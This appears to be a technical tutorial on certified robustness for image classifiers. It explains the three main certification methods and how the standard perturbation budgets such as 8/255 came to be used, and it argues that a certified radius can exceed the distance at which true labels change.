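# Choosing the certified radius: perturbation budgets and invariance-based adversarial examples

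## What a robustness certificate proves and what it assumes

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that two groups of researchers independently found that a change too small for a person to notice can make a trained network return the wrong label. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the usual kind, the sensitivity-based adversarial example, the predicted label changes while the true label stays the same.

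Many defences against adversarial examples worked only until someone designed a better attack. A robustness certificate is meant to end that cycle by proving, sometimes with a stated probability, that a classifier's output is constant within a given distance of an input. The certified radius is the distance up to which the proof holds for that input. Engineers would also like to know that the classifier is correct within that distance, but that depends on the true label, which no certificate establishes.

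### Distances and balls

Take a greyscale picture of four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white: (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4). Someone alters it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4), so the first pixel rises by 0.3 and the second falls by 0.4. Three measures of the size of this change are in common use:

- The ℓ0 distance is the number of changed values, here 2.
- The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
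- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, here 0.4.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an evaluation allows. All inputs within the budget form a ball around the original. For an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the ball around the four-pixel picture contains every picture whose first pixel lies between 0.1 and 0.3, whose second lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and so on. Evaluations on colour photographs often use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file.

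A certified radius is hard to interpret without knowing which distance metric it uses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each.

### Three ways to obtain a certificate

We can compare the methods using a toy classifier that sorts four-pixel pictures into "bright" and "dark". Its score for "bright" is the sum of the four pixel values, and its score for "dark" is always 1.5. The example picture's pixels sum to 2.0, so the classifier outputs "bright".

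Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on every number inside the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe the steps in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. The intervals start as each pixel value plus or minus ε. A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b turns an interval with centre μ and half-width r into one with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. An activation function that never decreases maps the ends of the old interval to the ends of the new one. If the lower bound on the predicted label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other label's score, no input in the ball can change the prediction. For the toy classifier at ε = 0.1, the "bright" score lies between 1.6 and 2.4 and the "dark" score stays at 1.5, so the certificate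 holds. In deep networks the intervals can grow far too wide, because the method treats every value as free to reach its extreme independently of the rest. Gowal and colleagues trained their networks to keep the intervals narrow. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the intervals alone bounded the error at 8.21%, and a much slower solver lowered the bound only to 8.05%.

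Lipschitz methods bound how fast the scores can change as the input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant L if an input change of a given length moves the vector of scores by at most L times that length. The margin is the top score's lead over the runner-up, and for ℓ2 distance the certified radius is margin/(√2·L). The √2 appears because one change can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at once. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this relation to certify large networks. The toy classifier has a margin of 0.5 and L = 2, which gives a radius of about 0.18. The nearest picture that changes its output is 0.25 away, so the certified radius is valid but smaller than it could be. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an L for a whole network, but this L is usually much larger than necessary, and researchers now mostly build networks from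 layers whose constant is 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Randomized smoothing does not need access to the inside of the network. Cohen and colleagues build a smoothed classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input and returns the label the base network gives most often. If that label has probability p above one half, the smoothed classifier's output is constant within an ℓ2 radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof considers the worst base network compatible with p, which has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the change in the input. For that network, a change of length d lowers the label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as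 long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.1, noise spreads the toy classifier's "bright" score with a standard deviation of 0.2. The margin of 0.5 is 2.5 standard deviations, so p = Φ(2.5) ≈ 0.994 and R = 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. R equals the exact distance to the boundary, as it always does for a linear classifier.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and left at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returned too large a radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this sampling limits the radius to about 3.8σ, even if every copy receives the same label. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) replace the sampling at the time of use with a single pass through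 a second trained network, but the guarantee is still that the smoothed classifier is constant on a ball.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Accuracy under attack is instead the share that the classifier still labels correctly after an algorithm has searched for a change within the budget that causes an error.

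The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) explain in *LiST*. Certified accuracy can be too low because the bounds are cautious, and accuracy under attack can be too high because the search may miss the worst change. Gowal and colleagues attacked their network on a handwritten eight, using 200 steps and ten random restarts, and found no change within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 that fooled it. Exhaustive search then found one that made the network classify the eight as a two. The gap between the two measures can still be small. For their best MNIST network at the same budget, the error under attack was 2.11% and the verified error was 2.23%, so the true robust accuracy was between 97.77% and 97.89%.

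Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) raised the figure at 0.5 to 56% by training on adversarial examples. Better methods have kept raising these numbers, but a larger certified radius is not necessarily an improvement.

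All of these figures, for both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, are measured against the original test labels. The classifier is counted as correct on a changed picture if it gives the label of the original picture. Nobody checks whether that label still fits the changed picture.

### From a constant output to a correct one

The inference from a certificate to a claim of correctness runs as follows, for an input x that the classifier labels correctly:

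1. The classifier's output is the same for every input within ε of x. The certificate proves this.
2. The true label is the same for every input within ε of x. The evaluator assumes this.
3. Therefore the classifier is right for every input within ε of x.

On a test set, the evaluator can use the label to check whether the classifier is right at x, but in operation there is no label. Brau and colleagues stress that certification shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong at x, it stays wrong throughout the ball. Certifying correctness would require access to the true label while the system runs, and they see no current method that comes close to achieving this.

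Premise 2 needs a source of true labels for inputs that appear in no dataset. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call it the labelling oracle. The label oracle O assigns every possible input its true label, or the symbol ⊥ if the input has none, as with a picture of static in a digit task. In practice the oracle is a panel of people. For an input x with true label y, the label-preserving radius is

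ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ },

the size of the smallest change Δ that gives x a different true label. If the ball reaches that change, premise 2 is false. Premise 2 therefore requires ε to be smaller than ε*(x). (The condition is slightly weaker than the premise, since a ball below ε*(x) may still contain pictures that people cannot label at all, and for those there is no right answer to give.)

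ε*(x) depends on the input, the task and the distance metric, not on the classifier. All three certification methods use only the network's weights or outputs, so they cannot detect when a radius exceeds ε*(x).

In the toy classifier's case, suppose people call a four-pixel picture bright if its average value is above 0.45, and dark otherwise. The example picture averages 0.5. Lowering each pixel by 0.05 makes it dark, so ε*(x) is 0.05 in ℓ∞ distance and 0.1 in ℓ2 distance. In ℓ0 distance it is 1, because lowering a single pixel by 0.2 is enough. The certificates above extend further, to 0.1 in ℓ∞ distance and to 0.18 and 0.25 in ℓ2 distance. Those proofs are sound, but the picture (0.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3) lies in the certified ℓ∞ ball and averages 0.4, so people would call it dark while the classifier provably returns "bright". This is an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning that the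 true label has changed but the predicted label has not. Tramèr and colleagues constructed such inputs for an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two definitions of robustness. Under the "constant in the ball" definition, a classifier's output at every point near an input x must match the true label of x. Under the "exact in the ball" definition, it must match the true label of the nearby point itself. The paper's clearest example is parity, where the inputs are strings of bits and the label depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping a bit in any of those positions changes the true label, so if the budget allows one flip, the correct labelling rule fails the constant-in-the-ball test at every input. A perfect classifier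 would therefore have a robust accuracy of zero under that definition, and any classifier that did better would have to mislabel some inputs.

The constant version is the usual measure largely because it is convenient. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that it needs only the test labels, while the exact version needs the true label at every point of the ball. According to *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023), the competing definitions become equivalent when the allowed changes never alter a true label. The constant version is therefore a fair stand-in for correctness where premise 2 holds.

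### The constant classifier

A classifier that returns "seven" for every picture has an unlimited certified radius, since no change to the picture can alter the output, but it is useless. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to separate two kinds of error. The constant classifier has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, but one can turn a seven into any other digit without changing the output.

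Some measures of progress give a high score to such a classifier. Sun and colleagues examine the average certified radius, which averages the radius over a test set and counts wrong predictions as zero. They prove that a classifier with one fixed output can reach any average, given enough noise samples. In their example, with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 50 samples per input, the constant classifier has an average radius of 0.565. A classifier whose base network gives each input the right label under noise 90% of the time reaches only 0.544. This second classifier scores higher at 100 samples, but the constant classifier scores higher from 200 upward.

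Certified accuracy is a better safeguard, because the inputs that a constant classifier gets wrong do not raise its score. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Gowal and colleagues put the verified error of a constant classifier at 99.9%, so its certified accuracy is 0.1%. That score stays the same at every radius, while the scores of useful classifiers fall as the radius grows. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that in a bounded input space, robustness at a large enough radius requires the classifier to be constant everywhere. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 1 is always large enough, because every ball then contains every possible image. At that radius, only a constant classifier can have a certified accuracy above zero.

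## Where the standard radii come from

An evaluator has to pick a radius between 0 and 1, and most use one from an earlier paper. In ℓ∞ distance the usual values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes), and 4/255 and 16/255 on ImageNet. In ℓ2 distance they include 0.5 and 36/255. Each radius needs to stay below the label-preserving radius ε*(x), so it matters whether the researchers who introduced these values considered that condition. Some of them explained their choice, but several did not.

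### From the smallest change to a fixed budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) without setting a budget. For each picture, they searched for the change of smallest ℓ2 length that made a network return a chosen wrong label, then measured its size. They reported the root-mean-square change per pixel, and the averages for six MNIST classifiers ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so multiplying by √784 = 28 gives ℓ2 lengths of about 1.6 to 3.9. For AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, the average over 64 pictures was 0.0065, or less than two brightness steps.

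"Intriguing properties of neural networks" assumes that "imperceptibly tiny perturbations of a given image do not normally change the underlying class". The assumption that the true label stays constant is limited here to changes that nobody can see.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a faster attack with a fixed budget, ε. The attack computes the gradient of the network's loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss, and then moves every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that increases it. Whoever runs the attack has to choose ε beforehand.

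"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies a small ε by the limited precision of image files. An 8-bit file discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not change its answer when no pixel changes by more than that. But these small changes can add up. In a linear classifier with n inputs and an average weight of size m, an attack that changes every input by ε can shift the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 1/255 can shift the score by about 12m, as much as changing 12 inputs of average weight from minimum to maximum. The precision argument also explains the choice of ℓ∞ distance, because precision limits each pixel separately.

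On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, which they describe as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network has rescaled its input. On MNIST they used 0.25, about 64 brightness steps, which is too large to justify by pixel precision. They explain in a footnote that MNIST images are essentially binary, with each pixel recording ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 and gave no reason. They had rescaled those images beforehand, so 0.1 does not convert directly into brightness steps.

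The ink argument supports any ε below 0.5, so it would admit 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 as readily as 0.25. If a blank pixel is 0 and an inked one is 1, a perturbation that small keeps the blank pixel below one half and the inked pixel above it, and rounding recovers the original picture. But the argument shows only that rounding works, and a person reads the picture without rounding it. Goodfellow and colleagues' remark that people can read the digits is separate evidence, and they made it about 0.25.

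### 16/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured the accuracy of an ImageNet network at budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. Under the one-step attack, accuracy halved at the smallest budget, stayed roughly level up to 32/255, and fell almost to zero at 128/255, where people could no longer recognise the pictures. For the rest of the study, in which they printed the altered pictures and photographed the printouts, they used budgets of at most 16/255.

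They gave two reasons for that limit. Changes of this size are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)", and attacks within the limit already fooled the network often. The first reason is about what people notice, and the paper illustrates it with sample images. The second is about the strength of the attacks and has no bearing on true labels.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported ImageNet results at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 without explaining the choice of values. Each is twice the one before, which suggests a sweep across sizes rather than four separate judgements about what people can see. Both 4/255 and 8/255 were already in use on ImageNet before they became standard.

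The value of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 goes back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They trained networks on the worst changes that a multi-step attack could find within the budget, a method called adversarial training. Their budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and they gave no reason for either number. They did say that the set of allowed changes should capture "perceptual similarity between images", and that the ℓ∞ ball was a natural choice that others had recently studied. They considered better notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future work.

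Mądry and colleagues also identified a budget that is certainly too large. If an attacker may change each pixel by more than 0.5, every picture can become the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell the grey pictures apart. They raised this against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That paper's evaluation used only the one-step attack, which never produced the grey picture.

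Other researchers were still using other values. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) includes CIFAR-10 results at 16/255, twice Mądry's budget. But 8/255 had an advantage because Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack their networks. Anyone who did so had to use the same budget for their results to be comparable with the published accuracy. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) also adopted Mądry's MNIST budget of 0.3, along with the rest of his attack settings.

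Kannan and colleagues said they used a norm limit because this simplified task is "more amenable to benchmark evaluations". But they expected real attackers to do things that are hard to describe with a norm ball. They tested changes of up to 16/255 on ImageNet and 12/255 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and gave no reason for either figure.

### How 8/255 became a leaderboard setting

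By 2020 there were thousands of papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which of their defences worked. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a set of public leaderboards that rank networks by their accuracy under a fixed set of four attacks. They note that before then, researchers commonly tested new attacks on the networks that Mądry's group and one other group had released. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

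A ranking needs one budget for all entries. Croce and colleagues set it at 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance and 0.5 in ℓ2 distance for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ distance for ImageNet. They used thresholds "established in the literature" rather than deriving their own. These thresholds were chosen "such that the true label should stay the same" for ordinary inputs.

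That sentence states the right condition, but the literature gives little support for it. The choice of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 traces back to Mądry and colleagues, who gave no reason for the number. The nearest stated reason is the remark about small noise at 16/255, which also covers 8/255. But that was a judgement about ImageNet photographs, which contain far more pixels than CIFAR-10 pictures. The choice of 4/255 on ImageNet traces back to the sweep of 2016, which was also unexplained.

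The leaderboards also use the same budget for tasks with 10 classes and with 100. Splitting a class into finer ones can shrink ε*(x) but never increase it, because a change that used to stay within the class may now cross a boundary. A budget that is safe for distinguishing cats from lorries may therefore be too large for distinguishing maples from oaks.

RobustBench gives no separate justification for its ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is not equivalent to 8/255. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the picture, moves each value by about 2.3/255. At higher resolution, the same length moves each value less. In a picture of 224 × 224 colour pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, it moves each value by only 0.33/255 when spread evenly. So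 when Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet networks at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, they allowed a much fainter overall change than the CIFAR-10 leaderboard allows at the same radius.

A common budget does let researchers measure progress. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and the top leaderboard entry, from March 2021, kept 66.56%. Both networks were attacked within the same ball, so the gain is meaningful even if 8/255 is an arbitrary size.

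The same arrangement makes the standard budget hard to change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) similarly lists overfitting to the set of changes used in training as a drawback of adversarial training. Croce and colleagues wanted their test budgets to match those submitters had trained for. A new test budget would put every existing entry at a disadvantage, and a submitter who trains for a budget other than the one tested loses rank.

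Croce and colleagues repeat a criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, used "excessively large perturbations", but they do not say at what size a perturbation becomes excessive.

RobustBench reports only accuracy under attack and does not rank certificates. It also excludes classifiers with random components, which rules out randomized smoothing. Even so, many certification papers use the same perturbation budgets, and the other standard values come from certification research.

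### Budgets that certificates could reach

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) trained networks to minimise a provable upper bound on their error. They describe 8/255 as "the amount typically considered in empirical works" and report results at that radius, but their headline CIFAR-10 result is at 2/255. They give no reason for choosing the smaller value, though their results suggest one. An earlier certification paper had already used 2/255.

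Their best classifiers were cascades, in which each network handles only the inputs that the previous ones could not certify. The table gives the best verified error at each budget, next to the same cascade's error on unaltered pictures.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Verified error | Error on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 33.64% | 33.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 36.41% | 35.93% |
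| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.95% | 70.77% |

A researcher who wanted to show that certification worked had good reason to report results at 2/255. At that radius, the new method more than halved the previous best verified error of 80%. At 8/255, the cascade misclassified 71% of unaltered images, compared with 90% for a classifier that always returns the same label.

The MNIST budgets have a similar history. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* lists 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 among seven values at which attacks raised the error of one classifier, and Kurakin and colleagues gave no reason for any of them. At 0.1, Wong and colleagues lowered the best verified error from 5.8%, a 2017 result, to 3.13%. Their verified error at 0.3 was still above 33%, and Gowal and colleagues reduced it to about 8% later in 2018. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could study a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4.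 The budget grew as the methods improved, and nobody in this sequence appears to have first shown that digits keep their labels at the larger budget.

*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attempt to retrain Mądry's MNIST network with adversarial training at every budget from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Training did not succeed above 0.3. The paper calls this understandable because such large distortions are clearly perceptible. But visibility to people does not explain why a network fails to learn, and the later certificates at 0.4 show that other methods could exceed that budget. Mądry and colleagues had seen a related failure in networks that were too small for the budget, which ended up assigning every picture to the same class.

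### Matching the volumes of two balls

The ℓ2 budget of 36/255 has an explicit derivation. Wong and colleagues wanted an ℓ2 experiment comparable with their ℓ∞ experiments, so they looked for an ℓ2 ball with approximately the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball. For a picture with d values they used

ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞,

and called it an overapproximation within a constant factor. They report the results as 1.58 for MNIST, matched to 0.1, and 36/255 for CIFAR-10, matched to 2/255. For MNIST they add that 1.58 is roughly half the smallest ℓ2 distance between any two digits in the dataset.

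They do not state the value of d, and working backwards turns up an oddity. The calculations from here to the end of this subsection are arithmetic that their paper does not contain. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞ is a cube with volume (2ε∞)^d. An ℓ2 ball of radius ε₂ has volume π^(d/2) ε₂^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Setting the two equal gives the exact radius

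ε₂ = (2/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) · ε∞,

which for large d is close to √(2d/(πe)) · ε∞. The simpler formula is too large by a factor of √(e/2), or about 1.17.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | d | √(d/π) · ε∞ | Exact equal-volume radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 784 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,024 | 36.1/255 | 31.1/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3,072 | 62.5/255 | 53.7/255 |

The MNIST figure fits the formula, but the CIFAR-10 figure of 36/255 fits only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. The attacker can change all three colour values of each pixel, so d should be 3,072. The formula then gives about 62.5/255, and exact volume matching gives about 53.7/255. Most likely, someone counted pixels instead of colour values. The budget in use is about two thirds of the equal-volume radius, which in 3,072 dimensions makes the ball's volume smaller than the cube's by a factor of about 10⁵³⁴.

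Correcting d would not make the two budgets equivalent, because ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls of equal volume barely overlap in high dimensions. At a random point in the cube around a CIFAR-10 image with ε∞ = 2/255, each value has changed by a random amount between −2/255 and 2/255, with an average square of ε∞²/3. The ℓ2 length of the total change is therefore close to √(3072/3) × 2/255 = 64/255, and it rarely differs from this by more than about 1/255. The ℓ2 ball with the same volume as the cube has a radius of only 53.7/255, so almost every point of the cube lies outside it.

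Likewise, a random change from that ball almost always puts the picture outside the cube, because about 120 of the 3,072 values typically change by more than 2/255 and one is enough. The two balls therefore have almost no pictures in common, even though they have the same volume.

A certified ℓ2 radius R covers every ℓ∞ change up to R/√d, because moving all d values by t gives a change of ℓ2 length t√d. For R = 36/255 on CIFAR-10, this is 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step and about a third of the 2/255 that the budget was meant to match. In an 8-bit image, the certificate covers a one-step change to any 1,296 of the 3,072 values, or a 36-step change to a single value.

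### The cap on smoothing radii

The maximum radius in papers on randomized smoothing depends mainly on the noise level σ and the number of noisy copies. The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) would be infinite at p = 1, but a lower bound on p from a finite number of copies stays below 1 even when all the copies agree.

Suppose all n copies receive the same label. If the true probability of that label were q, this would happen with probability qⁿ. To keep the chance of reporting a bound above the true probability at α, the method solves qⁿ = α and reports q = α^(1/n). With Cohen and colleagues' settings, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, no picture can receive a certified radius above about 3.81σ, which matches the limit of about 3.8σ that Sun and colleagues point out.

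| Noise σ | Largest possible ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 3.81 |

Beyond the cap, certified accuracy is zero for every network. Even the constant classifier receives 3.81σ and no more.

More copies raise the cap slowly. A million copies bring it to about 4.35σ, and reaching 5σ takes roughly 24 million. That would take more than seven hours per ImageNet picture at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported. Raising σ takes far less computation, but it also hides more of the picture from the base network. To certify anything at a radius of 3.0 with 100,000 copies, σ must be at least 0.79, which means the typical noise in a pixel is most of the difference between black and white.

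The largest radius in a results table therefore depends partly on which noise levels the researchers chose. The same maximum applies to a clear picture of a dog and to one that could pass for a wolf, although a much smaller change may turn the second into a picture of a wolf.

### Four kinds of reason

These values were chosen for four kinds of reasons: what people perceive, the precision of the image format, comparability between results, and what the methods of the time could achieve. Where nobody stated a reason, the table gives the one the circumstances suggest and marks it as inferred.

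| Budget | Reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 0.007, ImageNet | Smallest bit of an 8-bit image (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Precision |
| ℓ∞ 0.25, MNIST | Near-binary pixels, and people can still read the digits (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Perception |
| ℓ∞ 16/255, ImageNet | Looks like small noise, and attacks already succeed (Kurakin and colleagues) | Perception, achievability |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, MNIST | None given by Mądry and colleagues; later papers copied it | Comparability (inferred) |
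| ℓ∞ 0.1 and 0.4, MNIST | None found; certification reached 0.1 first and 0.4 later | Achievability (inferred) |
| ℓ∞ 8/255, CIFAR-10 | None given by Mądry and colleagues; Croce and colleagues adopted it for ranking | Comparability |
| ℓ∞ 4/255, ImageNet, and ℓ2 0.5, CIFAR-10 | "Established in the literature" (Croce and colleagues) | Comparability |
| ℓ∞ 2/255, CIFAR-10 | None given; verified error was far lower than at 8/255 (Wong and colleagues) | Achievability (inferred) |
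| ℓ2 36/255, CIFAR-10 | Volume matched to ℓ∞ 2/255 (Wong and colleagues) | Comparability |
| ℓ2 radii in smoothing | Noise level and number of samples | Achievability |

These reasons differ in how strongly they support the assumption that the true label stays constant. For changes of about one brightness step or less, precision supports it strongly, because two pictures that an image file stores identically must have the same label. Perception is relevant for larger changes, provided that someone has checked the particular dataset and budget. Comparability and achievability give no support, because two networks can be compared fairly at a radius where half the labels have changed, and a method can certify a radius at which every picture's true label has changed.

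Wong and colleagues ended their paper by saying that deciding which perturbations a network "should" resist is one of the major challenges for the field. Most later evaluations have instead reused a number from this table, and an engineer who does the same is relying on the original reason for choosing that number, whatever it was.

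## Invisible changes, label-preserving changes and attacker limits

Some of the standard budgets rest on a remark about perception, such as the observation that a change of 16/255 looks like small noise. That remark is about when people notice a change, whereas premise 2 is about when they would give the picture a different label. Researchers usually worry about altered inputs because an attacker might supply them, which brings in a third quantity. A radius may therefore mark any of these points:

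- **Visibility threshold:** the smallest change that a person notices.
- **Label-preserving radius, ε*(x):** the smallest change that gives the input a different true label.
- **Attacker's limit:** the largest change that an attacker is able to make.

A certified radius has to stay below ε*(x) to support a claim of correctness. To support a claim of security as well, it has to reach the attacker's limit, so both claims can hold only where that limit is below ε*(x). Whether a perturbation is visible matters only if the attacker has to avoid detection.

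### Visibility and the true label

Suppose someone paints a black frame, one pixel wide, over the mid-grey edges of a CIFAR-10 picture of a frog. Everyone can see the frame and still calls the picture a frog. The frame covers 124 pixels, or 372 colour values, and lowers each value by 0.5. That is 16 times the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the change's ℓ2 length of 9.6 is 19 times the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A different change of the same length might turn the frog into a cat, so this example does not show that ε*(x) exceeds 9.6.

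A small lesion on a medical scan is the opposite case. On a greyscale scan of 224 × 224 pixels, the lesion might be a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, 8/255 brighter than the tissue around it. Darkening the patch to match that tissue changes 25 of 50,176 pixels, with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 and an ℓ2 length of about 0.16. A radiologist who sees only the edited scan would not notice the edit, but the correct label is now "no lesion". A classifier certified to return "no lesion" within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 of the edited scan will therefore miss the lesion in the original. Tramèr and colleagues expect this problem in any image dataset with small objects, because a small ℓ2 change can cover one.

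A strict enough definition of invisibility would exclude the lesion, because people who label by looking would have to give the same label to two pictures that nobody could tell apart under any conditions. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) treat indistinguishable changes as content-preserving by definition. But they also point out that whether a person notices a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for it. A threshold measured on casual viewers may be well above the smallest change that matters to a specialist.

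The usual distances are also poor measures of how visible a change is. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a photograph by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most pictures, is a large change in any ℓp distance.

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, judge that a perturbation on CIFAR-10 becomes visible beyond 16/255 and that a person would no longer recognise the class beyond 30/255. They show sample pictures at both sizes. Neither figure is a lower bound on ε*(x). The attack used to make the pictures searched for changes that fool a network, and a change designed to alter what people see might succeed at a smaller size. An unrecognisable picture may also have no label at all rather than a new one. Bouniot and colleagues use the same two limits on CIFAR-100, despite its finer classes.

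### What attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues examined the rules that researchers set for attackers. In well over fifty recent papers on defences, the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it by at most ε in some ℓp distance. Many of these papers present their work as a contribution to security. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face this rule, and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit. The last column of the table relates each type of attacker to the quantities above.

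| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Relevant limit |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | No compelling example found | Visibility threshold |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Content, however large the change |
| Any input that looks ordinary to people nearby | A banned visitor disguising their face while guards watch | None that is a distance, as there is no original |
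| Any input that carries a required content | Spam images, malware | None that is a distance |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | None that is a distance |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change. Some attackers would benefit from subtlety, because it makes an attack easier to deny or lets it run longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try an obvious one. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for instance, will put up with cropping or a large border as long as they can follow the fight.

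The most common motivating example in these papers is a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. These attacks exceed ε*(x). When a bag covers the sign, a classifier that reports no stop sign is correct, but the car still fails to stop. A larger certified radius would not help. Designers have to make the car safe at junctions with missing signs, which also occur without an attacker.

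Some attackers can submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Any classifier with a nonzero test error is vulnerable, and a defence that raises the error on unaltered inputs makes the attack easier. Wong and colleagues' best cascade at 8/255 misclassified 71% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, so it would offer little protection against this attack.

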